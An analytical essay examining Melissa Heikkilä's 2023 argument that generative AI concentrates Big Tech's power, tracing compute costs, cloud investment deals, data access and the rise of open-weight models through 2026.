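# Melissa Heikkilä on how generative AI concentrates Big Tech's power

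## What Heikkilä argued in 2023

Melissa Heikkilä is a journalist from Finland who covers artificial intelligence. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, she argued in MIT Technology Review that generative AI (systems that produce text, images, video or code) would make a few large technology companies more powerful unless regulators acted soon. The argument came from the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit, and Heikkilä interviewed its managing director, Sarah Myers West, for the piece.

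Heikkilä joined MIT Technology Review in May 2022 after working at Politico Europe, The Economist and the Finnish newspaper Helsingin Sanomat. At Politico she covered technology policy in Brussels while the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, was taking shape. At the magazine she wrote The Algorithm, a Monday newsletter on AI. The April piece began as an issue of The Algorithm, and the magazine described its newsletters as "conversational and chatty" in its entry for the Online Journalism Awards (2023), which partly explains why the piece takes a side so quickly. She later left for the Financial Times, as Talking Biz News reported in *Financial Times hires Heikkila as AI correspondent*.

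A foundation model is a large model, such as those behind ChatGPT, that a developer trains on broad data and can then adapt to many uses. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, needed to train such a model and run it for users. Developers who don't own enough compute rent it from cloud providers, the three largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Big Tech usually means those three plus Meta and Apple, though in AI the term mostly refers to the firms with large data centres. Heikkilä uses the term without listing companies.

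### The argument of 18 April

Heikkilä's article, *Generative AI risks concentrating Big Tech's power. Here's how to stop it* (2023), came out a week after AI Now launched its report. That report ran to 103 pages, and its first chapter, going by the contents list in NISO's *AI Now 2023 Landscape Report (Policy)* (2023), was about large AI models entrenching Big Tech. Heikkilä's version is a few hundred words long and goes roughly like this:

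1. The AI boom depends on large amounts of data and on enough compute to process it.
2. Only Big Tech companies really have both.
3. The startups behind the best-known products get data and compute through deals with those companies.
4. So the boom will concentrate Big Tech's power further, unless regulators act now.
5. A new hype cycle is just beginning, which gives regulators an unusual chance to act early.

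Companies building AI in 2023 did depend on data and compute, but Myers West herself has since suggested that this dependence isn't inherent to the technology. "There are many different ways of building AI," she said in a passage that appears in AI Now Institute's *What If Tech Execs Don't Really Need All These Data Centers*, some of them more efficient and less power-intensive. She argues that the industry settled on very large models partly because companies with cloud businesses had dominated the leading labs for a decade. If she is right, the owners of compute helped to make compute decisive. Heikkilä's argument would still hold, but only conditionally, since a cheaper way of building good models would seriously weaken it.

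Heikkilä's claim that only Big Tech has the inputs looks much stronger for compute than for data. Data centres full of specialised chips are expensive and take years to build. Data is less clear-cut, because a startup that can scrape training text from the web doesn't need Google or Microsoft to supply that text. Heikkilä mentions in the same article that Italy had blocked ChatGPT over allegations that OpenAI had illegally scraped personal data from the web. The large companies do hold records that nobody can scrape, such as search queries, and those may matter a good deal, but Heikkilä doesn't separate the two kinds of data. She also leaves out the standing that governments give these firms as national assets, which AI Now's researchers had listed as a third advantage, according to a press excerpt on the AI Now Institute's website.

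Heikkilä's two examples of startups are OpenAI and Stability AI, which made the image generator Stable Diffusion. She gives no partner, sum or contract term for either. Two years earlier, in the same magazine, Karen Hao's *Inside the fight to reclaim AI from Big Tech's control* (2021) had reported that Microsoft signed a $1 billion deal with OpenAI in 2019 in return for rights to commercialise its algorithms. That deal shows how dependence turns into power, which Heikkilä leaves implicit. A startup that trades away rights to its product, instead of only paying for servers, gives the larger company a share in its later success, so that success no longer counts straightforwardly as competition.

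It also brings in money, which Heikkilä never names as an input and discusses only through the startups' deals. Hao had raised it early, citing more than $140 billion a year from Google's advertising, $84 billion from Facebook's, and the $600 million that Google's parent company spent on the AI lab DeepMind in 2014. Heikkilä's omission is a little odd, because the same issue of The Algorithm includes a news item about Stability AI burning through its cash and struggling to find revenue. Anyone who can pay can rent compute, so a company in Stability's position arguably lacks compute because it lacks money. Another item reports that Elon Musk was founding a company to rival OpenAI, which suggests that a sufficiently rich founder could at least try to enter the field.

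Heikkilä predicts that the AI boom will concentrate power "even further." A few paragraphs later, she makes a claim about April 2023: "Right now, Big Tech has a chokehold on AI." The two claims need different evidence, and the one about 2023 could have been true even if the hold later loosened and the prediction turned out false.

It is also unclear who gains. Heikkilä treats the large companies as a bloc, while Myers West, whom she quotes, says more narrowly that "a couple of big tech firms are poised to consolidate power through AI". The large companies were also competing with each other. One news item under the article describes Google rebuilding its search engine because Microsoft's AI-powered Bing had become a threat. Large companies can gain power over startups while competing harder with each other, and someone who cares mainly about prices and choice will judge this differently from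 someone who cares about how many people get a say in the technology. Heikkilä hopes that the next decade of AI will be "more democratic and fair", which puts her closer to the second view.

Heikkilä's last point is that regulators have an early chance, because people now understand how AI can go wrong better than they understood the risks of earlier technologies, and because governments are paying attention. She was gloomier about how much people had learned in *Why the Stories We Tell About AI Matter with Melissa Heikkilä*, an interview on The Good Robot podcast from her time at the magazine. She compared generative AI with the rise of social media ten years before and said "we literally haven't learned anything", apart from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

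Among government actions, she lists a Chinese draft bill on generative AI, the EU's negotiations over the AI Act and its plans for a liability law, and the Biden administration's request for ideas on audits and pre-release standards. Almost none of that concerns market power. Audits and transparency rules might make a chatbot safer without changing its owner's position in the market. Her only evidence that regulators were ready to act on concentration is the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Its chair, Lina Khan, had pointed to Big Tech's advantage in data and computing power and vowed to protect competition in AI.

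### Whose claims they are

The central thesis of the April article is AI Now's, and Heikkilä says so. She then endorses it ("And it makes sense") and explains why in her own voice, so the reasoning about data, compute and startups is hers at least in the sense that she vouches for it. The word "chokehold" is also hers. The idea that 2023 was a "watershed moment" is Myers West's, and the next sentence, about the hype cycle, seems to continue Myers West's thought, although Heikkilä drops the attribution. The AI Now Institute reproduces this passage on its own website with the same attributions.

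In the second half, Heikkilä complains in her own voice that companies claim to welcome regulation while rushing out products that make things up, reproduce biases, infringe copyright and have security holes. The remedies promised in the headline, which come mostly from Myers West, are to enforce existing data protection and competition laws and to make companies show that a model is fit for release before they release it.

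Myers West is the only person Heikkilä quotes. The article includes no response from Microsoft, Google or OpenAI, or from an economist who thinks the market will correct itself. This is normal for an informal newsletter, but it makes the article better evidence of what AI Now thought, and that an experienced AI reporter found it convincing, than of whether the thesis could withstand determined criticism.

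Heikkilä writes that the FTC's new attention to AI is partly due to the many AI Now members, including Myers West, who had spent time at the agency lending it technical expertise. If people from AI Now had been advising the FTC, Khan's remarks about data and compute are not fully independent support for the thesis, though they may still be correct. Myers West has also made the case under her own name in the Financial Times piece *Competition authorities need to move fast and break up AI*, where she identifies herself as a former senior adviser on AI at the FTC. She names Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and writes that without robust enforcement of competition law, generative AI "could" cement Big Tech's advantage. That is more cautious than Heikkilä's claim that the boom "will" concentrate power if regulators don't act.

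Her willingness to take sides fits how she described her job. On The Good Robot, she called press attention "one of the most powerful tools we have" for holding technology companies to account in the absence of regulation. She also worried about rushed reporters picking up ready-made stories from companies. Picking one up from a think tank carries some of the same risk, though AI Now had far less to gain from the coverage than a company selling a chatbot.

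### Her other pieces that year

Heikkilä returned to the power of the large companies in June with *We are all AI's free data workers* (2023), about the people whose labour goes into AI models. Some are paid annotators, who rate a chatbot's answers so that developers can improve them. In Kenya, some of them earned less than $2 an hour for sorting through violent and sexual material. Heikkilä also writes that the rest of us work for AI companies unpaid, a point she took from a paper by researchers at four American universities. They argued that anyone who uploads photos to a public site, upvotes a comment on Reddit, labels pictures for a reCAPTCHA test or runs an online search is supplying training data to companies that will profit from it. Heikkilä herself adds that the balance of power is "heavily skewed" towards some of the biggest technology companies, and that changing it would take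 "nothing short of a data revolution and regulation."

Heikkilä's April argument was about the large companies' power over would-be competitors, who needed their compute. Her June piece criticized the same companies for their power over the public, who had no say in how companies used their data and no share of the proceeds. Breaking up the largest firms might help competitors but do nothing for the public, since fifty small companies can scrape people's photos as easily as five big ones can. The June piece also makes the data half of the April argument less clear, because much of the material Heikkilä describes is on the open web, where a startup can reach it too. Only some of it, such as the searches, stays with the company that collected it.

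The spread of free models posed the biggest challenge to the April thesis. On 12 May MIT Technology Review (2023) ran an article on open-source AI by Heikkilä's colleague Will Douglas Heaven. It opens with a leaked memo, reportedly by the Google engineer Luke Sernau, on the threat that open-source models posed to Big Tech's grip on AI. These models were smaller and cheaper than the best commercial ones and came close to matching them. If that continued, a startup might not need a deal with a large company. Heaven also raises the worry that the open-source boom depended on access that the top companies could withdraw if they became alarmed.

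Two months later Heikkilä covered the biggest such release in *Meta's latest AI model is free for all* (2023). She reported that Meta was letting anyone download its language model LLaMA 2 and build commercial products on it. She called the model open source, as people often do, but "open-weight" is more exact because the developer publishes the model's trained parameters. Companies that start from LLaMA 2 avoid the cost of training a foundation model, which is a real help to small firms. But Meta is a Big Tech company that had fallen behind and hoped to catch up with OpenAI by giving its work away. Two of the three launch partners that offered the download were Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud businesses, and the third was the startup Hugging Face. LLaMA 2 therefore lowered one barrier that Heikkilä had described in April, but small developers still relied on a large company's willingness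 to share its model, and often on another large company's servers.

People from AI Now drew the pessimistic conclusion in *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech*, an essay the magazine published on 5 December. Amba Kak, Myers West and Meredith Whittaker wrote it, as The Nation's *Silicon Landlords* confirms, though readers sometimes attribute it to Heikkilä because of its subject and venue. They argued that open-source AI "can't on its own offer escape velocity from industry concentration", since many open projects run on compute credits or revenue-sharing agreements with the same large companies. This extends the April argument about startups to open-source projects, which had looked like an exception.

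Heikkilä's review of the year focused less on Big Tech's power. *Four trends that changed AI in 2023*, her newsletter of 18 December, covers the rush of product launches, the gaps in what researchers know about language models, fears about human extinction going mainstream, and the arrival of regulation, but not compute or antitrust. She expects "more grassroots efforts to shift tech's power balance" in the coming year, but she is referring to artists and writers suing AI companies, and to tools like Nightshade, which lets artists alter their images to damage AI models trained on them.

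A short item at the bottom of that newsletter concerns Mistral, a French startup that Heikkilä counts among the year's challengers. Its cofounder Cédric O, a former digital minister, had successfully lobbied against parts of the AI Act that would have restricted the company's models. This is in tension with the April article's call for regulators to act, since Mistral was the kind of small competitor that the article wanted to see more of.

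## Why data, compute and money favour a few firms

Heikkilä drew on *AI Now 2023 Landscape* (Kak and Myers West, 2023), which sets out her argument more fully. Kak and Myers West wrote it to show policymakers how to confront the power of large technology companies, and the summary on the AI Now Institute's website lists three advantages those companies have in AI. They have a data advantage because they watch what people do online, which helps them build consumer products. They have a computing advantage because they own the data centres, when chips and skilled engineers are both scarce. They have a geopolitical advantage because governments increasingly treat them as strategic assets to be helped, and never restrained, in a race with China.

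Heikkilä left out geopolitical standing, which makes governments less willing to intervene but doesn't make a model cheaper to build. It is therefore relevant mainly to her hope that regulators would act.

Kak and Myers West call AI startups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". They mean that startups license their servers from the large companies and usually compete to be bought by one of them. The point about servers has held up fairly well, but the one about buyouts has not, at least for the leading developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to list its shares in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

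Kak and Myers West use Microsoft as their example of a large company using its control over an input. Microsoft supplied other companies with data from its search engine, Bing, and they write that it had begun threatening to restrict this data for customers who developed potential competitors to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They list the case under computing power, although it is about data, and the Bloomberg headline in their footnote refers more narrowly to rival AI search. A startup building a search chatbot needs an index of the web, so a supplier that sells its own search chatbot has an obvious reason to cut it off. This is only one case, and it involves only a threat, but it is better evidence than a list of assets because it concerns something a company did.

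### What training costs do to competition

In its summary, AI Now says little about the economics beyond noting that efficiencies of scale apply. Vipra and Korinek (2023) explain the mechanism in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a Brookings Institution working paper. The two groups knew each other's work. Vipra and Korinek thank Myers West for comments, and AI Now thanks Vipra in its report. Brookings discloses support from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, which might, if anything, have biased the paper in the companies' favour.

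Vipra and Korinek start from the costs. A developer pays for computing power, data sets, staff and energy before it has a model to sell, and that bill is the same whether one person or 100 million people end up using it. They cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4. Fine-tuning the model for a particular customer costs much less, and the customer often brings the data. Answering one more question costs very little. If F is the fixed cost, N the number of users and c the cost of serving each of them, then the average cost per user is

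F / N + c

and it falls as N grows.

Suppose, hypothetically, that two companies each spend $1 billion training equally good models. Training costs $10 per user for the company with 100 million users and $200 per user for the one with 5 million. If serving each user costs another $5, the larger company can make a profit by charging $20, while the smaller one would have to charge more than $205. If training had cost only $10 million, the training cost per user would be 10 cents for the larger company and $2 for the smaller one, which could plausibly make up the difference with better service.

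This is roughly why Vipra and Korinek expect two different markets. They think the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one producer can supply more cheaply than several. They expect intense competition among less capable models, where entry is cheaper.

Recent accounts fit the first part of this reasoning. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers (Herrera and Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). But Anthropic keeps paying to develop the next model, while the simple model treats training as a one-time cost. Having many users helps cover this recurring cost but doesn't eliminate it.

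Economies of scope add to the advantage. They exist when one company can make several products more cheaply than separate companies could. Vipra and Korinek give the example of a single language model that writes holiday itineraries and finds errors in code. In the invented case above, a company selling to both travellers and programmers could spread its $1 billion over both groups, while a rival serving only travellers could not.

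Vipra and Korinek are more cautious about the advantage of being first. In 2023 they expected the market to grow quickly and the technology to advance in occasional jumps. Under those conditions, they argue, an early leader keeps its lead only by continuing to spend heavily on products, marketing and distribution. They also consider network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people join, fairly minor so far. Chatbots benefit somewhat from users' conversations, which can become training data, but unlike users of a social network, people can switch to another chatbot without bringing their friends along.

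They also did not think that compute alone would keep everyone out. Microsoft had reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI's models, but in their view even such costs were "not high enough to deter entry for long" at the level of performance models had then reached. They thought the serious barrier was to building larger and more capable models. An entrant also needs skilled engineers. Training them takes years, so for some jobs it has to hire them away from the market leaders, presumably at higher pay.

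These factors explain why there might be few producers, but not which firms they will be. Vipra and Korinek name OpenAI, a startup, as the clear market leader in mid-2023. The argument that power concentrates in Big Tech, and not just in a few firms, also relies on even successful startups needing the large companies' money and servers.

### Investments that come back as cloud revenue

A developer has to pay for compute long before its model earns anything. A cloud provider can supply the money in return for shares or rights to the technology, and the developer then spends much of it on that provider's servers. If the developer also adapts its software to the provider's own chips, switching providers becomes harder. Some of the support comes as cloud credits, which a startup can spend only with the company that issued them. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership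 in AI* describes such credits as a way to steer what startups and academics build.

An arrangement like this can make the stake cheaper for a cloud provider than for anyone else. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a provider invests $1 billion and the developer spends $800 million of it on the provider's cloud. If that service costs $500 million to supply, the provider makes a $300 million profit on it, so it pays a net $700 million for shares that would cost an ordinary investor $1 billion. The provider saves this money only if it had spare capacity, because if other customers would have paid $800 million for the same servers, it would have made the $300 million anyway.

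In December 2023 Kak, Myers West and Meredith Whittaker described two such deals in *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech*. OpenAI had licensed GPT-4 and its other models exclusively to Microsoft in exchange for access to Microsoft's computing infrastructure. Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which pledged to use Trainium, Amazon's AI chip.

They were writing just after OpenAI's board had tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft backed Altman and promised to hire staff who wanted to leave, and Altman was soon back. The three authors take this as proof that such deals give large companies "profound control" over AI. It is decent evidence but perhaps not proof, because by their own account the board's decision seems to have surprised Microsoft. The investment hadn't let Microsoft prevent the decision, though Microsoft could make it very damaging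 afterwards.

OpenAI has since become less tied to Microsoft. It was at one point bound to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider, a clause that the companies later dropped, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced another set of changes. Microsoft lists the main ones:

- OpenAI can serve its products on any cloud, though Microsoft's Azure remains its primary provider and normally gets new products first.
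- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI goes on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap.

Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI and had paid in $11.9 billion of a promised $13 billion, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*, a Polish summary of Microsoft's annual report. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI, including revenue-share payments and cloud bills. This was about twice its total investment in the company. OpenAI has also committed to buying a further $250 billion of Azure services. In the quarter after June 2026, Microsoft recorded another $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11% of its revenue for the quarter, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*.

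Amazon and Anthropic have grown closer. *AI Power Couple Recommits* reports that when Amazon invested its second $4 billion, Anthropic agreed to train and run its models on Amazon's chips, though Amazon kept a minority stake and got no board seat. In April 2026 Anthropic announced another $5 billion from Amazon, with up to $20 billion more to follow, and Amazon announced that Anthropic would spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud within ten years. By the end of June, Amazon had invested $18 billion in total, according to EconoTimes. Its earlier $8 billion investment had been worth about $74 billion on paper, according to Fortune (2026), at a much lower valuation of Anthropic than investors later accepted.

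Anthropic is now committed to spending at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, an average of $11 billion a year, and must pay the difference if it uses less, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Microsoft and Amazon are due to receive far more than they invested, and most of that money has to come from the developers' customers or from other investors. "Circular" is therefore no longer quite the right word for either relationship, and the investments look more like a way to secure very large customers.

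The terms are also lopsided. As Herrera and Kahn point out, Anthropic must pay for much of its computing however little its models are used, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice. A fall in demand would hurt Anthropic well before it hurt its suppliers. But Anthropic has large contracts with Google and Microsoft as well as Amazon, and OpenAI can now choose among providers too. Each developer depends less on any one cloud provider than the 2023 deals suggested, though both still rely on the same small group.

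Kak, Myers West and Whittaker also claimed that startups need the large companies to reach buyers, which looks stronger now than it did then. Cloud providers' marketplaces, where businesses can buy Claude through a cloud account, produced 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. The same three providers sell AI products that compete with Anthropic's. Their claim that generative AI had no clear business model apart from raising cloud profits looks weaker now, since Anthropic's revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion.

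### Who holds the data

Data was the weaker half of Heikkilä's case in 2023, since a startup could scrape much of what it needed from the open web. Vipra and Korinek expected the open web to matter less as developers used up the good public text. Private collections would then set models apart, and large technology companies controlled most of the data that people generate online, including searches, emails, photos and videos. Developers can generate artificial training data instead, but doing so takes more computing power.

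In December 2024, Heikkilä and her colleague Stephanie Arnett reported in MIT Technology Review on the Data Provenance Initiative's audit of nearly 4,000 public data sets. The initiative is a group of researchers who trace where AI training data comes from. They found that over 70% of the speech and image data for video models came from YouTube, which Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns.

The paper's own numbers are slightly different. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) covers 3,916 data sets, in which YouTube supplies 71% of the video data and 69% of the speech data. The researchers did not audit still images, so "image" can only mean video here. These differences don't change the general picture, but the percentages are shares of the data in public collections, not of everything that AI companies train on.

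YouTube's terms of service forbid crawling, the automated copying of large numbers of pages or videos. The people who assembled these data sets evidently obtained the videos anyway, so the audit is better evidence that researchers depend on YouTube than that Google has shut them out. Google could still enforce its terms more strictly while using the videos for its own models. Myers West raised this risk in Heikkilä and Arnett's article, in a passage that the AI Now Institute reproduces, saying it is unclear how Google will make the data available to competitors when it develops AI models itself. She also objected to treating data as a "naturally occurring resource", because companies design the processes that produce it and the resulting data sets reflect their aims.

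Heikkilä and Arnett also cover exclusive deals, in which an AI company pays a publisher, forum or social network for its data. The licence fee is a fixed cost, like training, so it favours larger companies. For the invented companies from before, a $50 million licence costs 50 cents per user for the one with 100 million users and $10 per user for the one with 5 million. Exclusivity widens the gap because a market leader gains both from having the data and from keeping it from rivals, so it will often be willing to outbid a newcomer who would use the data equally well. University researchers and non-profits can hardly bid at all. OpenAI can afford such licences too, so these deals favour rich companies in general, and Big Tech only to the extent that it is richer or funds the companies that buy the licences.

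An audit of public data sets can't settle how large the data advantage is, because any such advantage would lie in proprietary training data, which the researchers could not see. Google's private collections might contain a larger share of YouTube videos than the public ones. Another developer's might contain a smaller share if it had licensed film archives or paid people to record new material. For text, the audit covers only the data that developers use to refine a model after its initial training, so it leaves out the huge quantities of web text used earlier. Filling these gaps would require records from the developers, and by 2023 OpenAI was already declining to disclose even the size of GPT-4.

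## Has the market become more concentrated since 2023?

Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues that large technology companies face real competition in AI despite their cheap servers, private data and stakes in rivals. Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks competition authorities assume too readily that digital markets end in monopoly. He sees newcomers entering quickly, customers choosing among many models, and free models undercutting paid ones. His information runs to the end of 2025.

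### The case that AI markets are competitive

Barnett mainly criticizes the theory of monopoly leverage, which holds that a company dominating one market can use its position to take over the next. For example, Microsoft could use its cloud business to dominate AI models. Economists of the Chicago school objected decades ago that a monopolist often gains nothing from taking over the second market. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers will pay $100 for an AI service and competing developers can supply the model part for $30. A company that controlled all the computing could charge $70 for it and take the whole profit. Owning a developer as well wouldn't make customers pay more than $100.

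Barnett accepts an important exception for cases where a dominant company may cut a rival off from supplies or customers, so that any newcomer has to enter two markets at once. A federal court accepted a version of this theory in 2001, in the US government's case against Microsoft. Microsoft had built its own browser into Windows and used restrictive contracts to keep Netscape's browser away from users. The theory would apply to AI if cloud providers were preventing developers from working with rival providers.

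Barnett finds little sign that the market has become more concentrated. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. OpenAI has licensed its chatbot to Apple, signed an $11.9 billion deal with the cloud company CoreWeave, and offered businesses its models for much less than Microsoft charges for competing products. Barnett adds that without Microsoft's money and servers, OpenAI might still be a relatively unknown startup.

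His investment data are less convincing. He reports that 13 large technology companies invested in 648 AI firms between July 2019 and December 2025, mostly makers of tools and applications. But he gets that total by adding up each investor's list, so he counts some firms more than once, and the model developer AI21 five times. He also writes that the large companies have absorbed only one model developer, Inflection, whose founders and senior staff Microsoft hired. Yet he describes Character.AI as a model developer too, and Google hired its founders in a deal worth an estimated $2.5 billion.

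A long list of competitors doesn't show that a market is unconcentrated, either. Barnett gives shares of the US chatbot market for December 2025: 75% for OpenAI, 9.4% for Microsoft's Copilot, 7.4% for the startup Perplexity and almost 6% for Google's Gemini. Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. Here it comes to about

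75² + 9.4² + 7.4² + 6² ≈ 5,800

and the US merger guidelines of 2023 call anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. Barnett welcomes the number of providers, but one of them has three quarters of the market. That provider is OpenAI, though, and Google is in fourth place, so the figures don't fit a simple story of Big Tech control.

Barnett concedes that the layers beneath the models are more concentrated, because chips and data centres cost so much. He lists four leading cloud providers (the usual three plus Oracle) and three sellers of AI chips, led by Nvidia. He also argues that capital can't be much of a barrier to entry, since startups building models have raised about $98.7 billion. That seems backwards, because if a handful of startups needed that much, the barrier is probably high. Elsewhere in the article, he calls entry "highly capital-intensive".

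### The open-source debate of 2023

Open-weight models are probably the best evidence for Barnett's view. He expects them to attract developers who don't want to pay, and to help more competitors enter. DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, developed its R1 chatbot partly from elements of models that Meta and Alibaba had given away. Barnett compares open-weight models with Android, the open-source phone system that came out in 2008. Nokia's system, Symbian, fell from 37% of the market in early 2009 to 4% in early 2014. But Android belongs to Google, so an open product replaced one dominant company with a Big Tech company.

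In 2023 Bruce Schneier and Jim Waldo wrote that open-source projects were creating "a more dynamic and inclusive A.I. landscape". Widder, Whittaker and Myers West (2023) quote this claim in *Open (For Business)* and reject it. They accept that open models let outsiders inspect, reuse and adapt a system, but openness doesn't supply the resources to train a model from scratch or make a large model cheap to run for many users. Even non-commercial projects usually lease their computing from large technology companies. Those companies also benefit when volunteers improve the companies' systems and build to their standards. Widder and colleagues noticed that some of the loudest lobbying to exempt open-source AI from regulation came from the companies that open-source AI was supposed to threaten.

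MIT Technology Review's May 2023 article on open-source AI gives some support for this. EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, needed a cloud company to sponsor its largest training run, which would otherwise have cost about $400,000. Its head of research, Stella Biderman, estimated that most groups could afford to train models of 6 to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when GPT-3 already had 175 billion. The chatbot HuggingChat relied on Open Assistant, a model that about 13,000 volunteers had helped train and that itself relied on Meta's LLaMA.

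Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's AI research, told the magazine she didn't know whether Meta would still be releasing its models in five years. Meta later turned to closed models, then partly returned to open ones in 2026. The article's warning that open-source developers could be left with outdated models hasn't come true, mainly because Chinese developers took over Meta's role.

### How far behind the open models are

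When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it was far behind OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* gives Llama 2 an average of 39.9 points on four benchmarks, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 had 94.1 points on a similar average and OpenAI's GPT-4o had 95.5.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days, from the first day a publicly available closed model reached a given score to the day a developer published the weights of a model with the same score.

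| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and it was 93 days behind the frontier. The lag had increased from 64 days because it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. These figures show no clear trend, since Llama 3.1 was about as close in 2024 as Kimi K3.1 Pro was in 2026. Open developers have kept pace with a fast-moving frontier but haven't caught up with it.

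Open models may be more than three months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index, and compares the gap in capability to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune models to public benchmarks, so the private results may be more reliable. Raschka points out that companies may also have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

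Buyers still have more choice than they had in 2023, when Vipra and Korinek considered OpenAI the clear market leader. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) lists the scores that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the leading models that October: 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 53 each for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kimi cost half as much as Opus 5.5 and the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model. By December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index that Raschka uses. The model market has become less concentrated, at least in the quality of what is on sale, and Google is the only Big Tech company among the three leading closed developers.

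Customers may not spread out in the same way. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert expects open models to win repetitive, automated work. He also thinks closed developers could pull ahead in one area by training their models directly on user feedback. That would give the companies with the most users an advantage that Vipra and Korinek thought fairly minor in 2023. Lambert thinks the long-run outcome depends more on economics than on ability, because developers need revenue to attract further investment.

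### Who owns the computing

Spending on data centres has risen sharply. Five technology companies planned to spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Amazon planned about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, a total of up to $740 billion. The AI Now Institute estimated that Big Tech spent just over $180 billion on data centres and infrastructure in 2024. The two totals may not cover exactly the same spending, but that could hardly explain a fourfold increase.

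Anthropic, one of the most successful newcomers, took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported in November 2026. At that rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion, less than a tenth of what the four companies planned to spend. It had also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years' revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic is counting on a lot more growth.

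These sums show how expensive it has become to compete in computing, but they don't show that Big Tech's share has grown. New suppliers have entered, including CoreWeave and OpenAI and SoftBank's $500 billion Stargate project. The AI Now Institute cites a 2024 estimate that the largest cloud providers will host 60 to 65% of all AI work by 2030, which would leave more than a third to everyone else.

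CoreWeave may be less of a competitor than it looks. When it prepared to sell shares in 2025, its financial documents showed that it had heavy debts and depended almost entirely on customers such as Microsoft. The AI Now Institute describes these customers as the companies CoreWeave was trying to compete with.

### Why the cloud companies might win either way

The AI Now Institute argues in its 2025 analysis of the market that the cloud providers gain no matter which developer succeeds. Every chatbot answer uses computing that somebody has to pay for. The owners of that computing control the supply if it stays scarce, and can serve more customers at lower cost if models become more efficient.

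The second half of that argument depends on demand. If the price of computing for one answer falls from 10 cents to 2 cents, cloud revenue falls too unless people ask for at least five times as many answers. AI Now expects them to, citing the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource in total when it becomes cheaper to use. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 was an early test, because its model seemed to need far less computing than rival models. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% in a day, while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose.

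But more revenue doesn't necessarily mean more profit. Cloud providers that compete hard would have to pass much of the saving on to customers, so AI Now's conclusion also requires fairly weak competition among them.

AI Now's other reason is that these companies control how AI products reach customers. Google can put Gemini into its search engine, Microsoft can put Copilot into its office software, and Amazon runs a marketplace for other developers' models. If good models become cheap and plentiful, a company that already has customers can use almost any of them. This seems right, although OpenAI's 75% share of US chatbot use shows that a startup with a popular product can still attract its own customers.

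AI Now goes too far in writing that "the house always wins". It argues that the large companies could put their data centres to other uses, or let leases lapse, if demand for AI collapsed, but it also acknowledges that buildings designed for dense clusters of AI chips are harder to convert. Investors have evidently considered the possibility of large losses. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that fears about the spending helped to reduce the value of technology shares by $1 trillion in October 2026.

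### The best model, or what every model needs

Barnett and AI Now agree on many of the facts. They mainly disagree about whether power comes from having the best model or from owning what every model needs. Barnett suggests that skilled developers are scarce, and that this gives companies like OpenAI bargaining power over cloud providers that can't match their models. In his view, competition law should protect consumers from harm, and how the two sides divide the profits is "a business matter" outside its concern. Heikkilä's article is largely about that division, so Barnett could be right about the law without refuting her.

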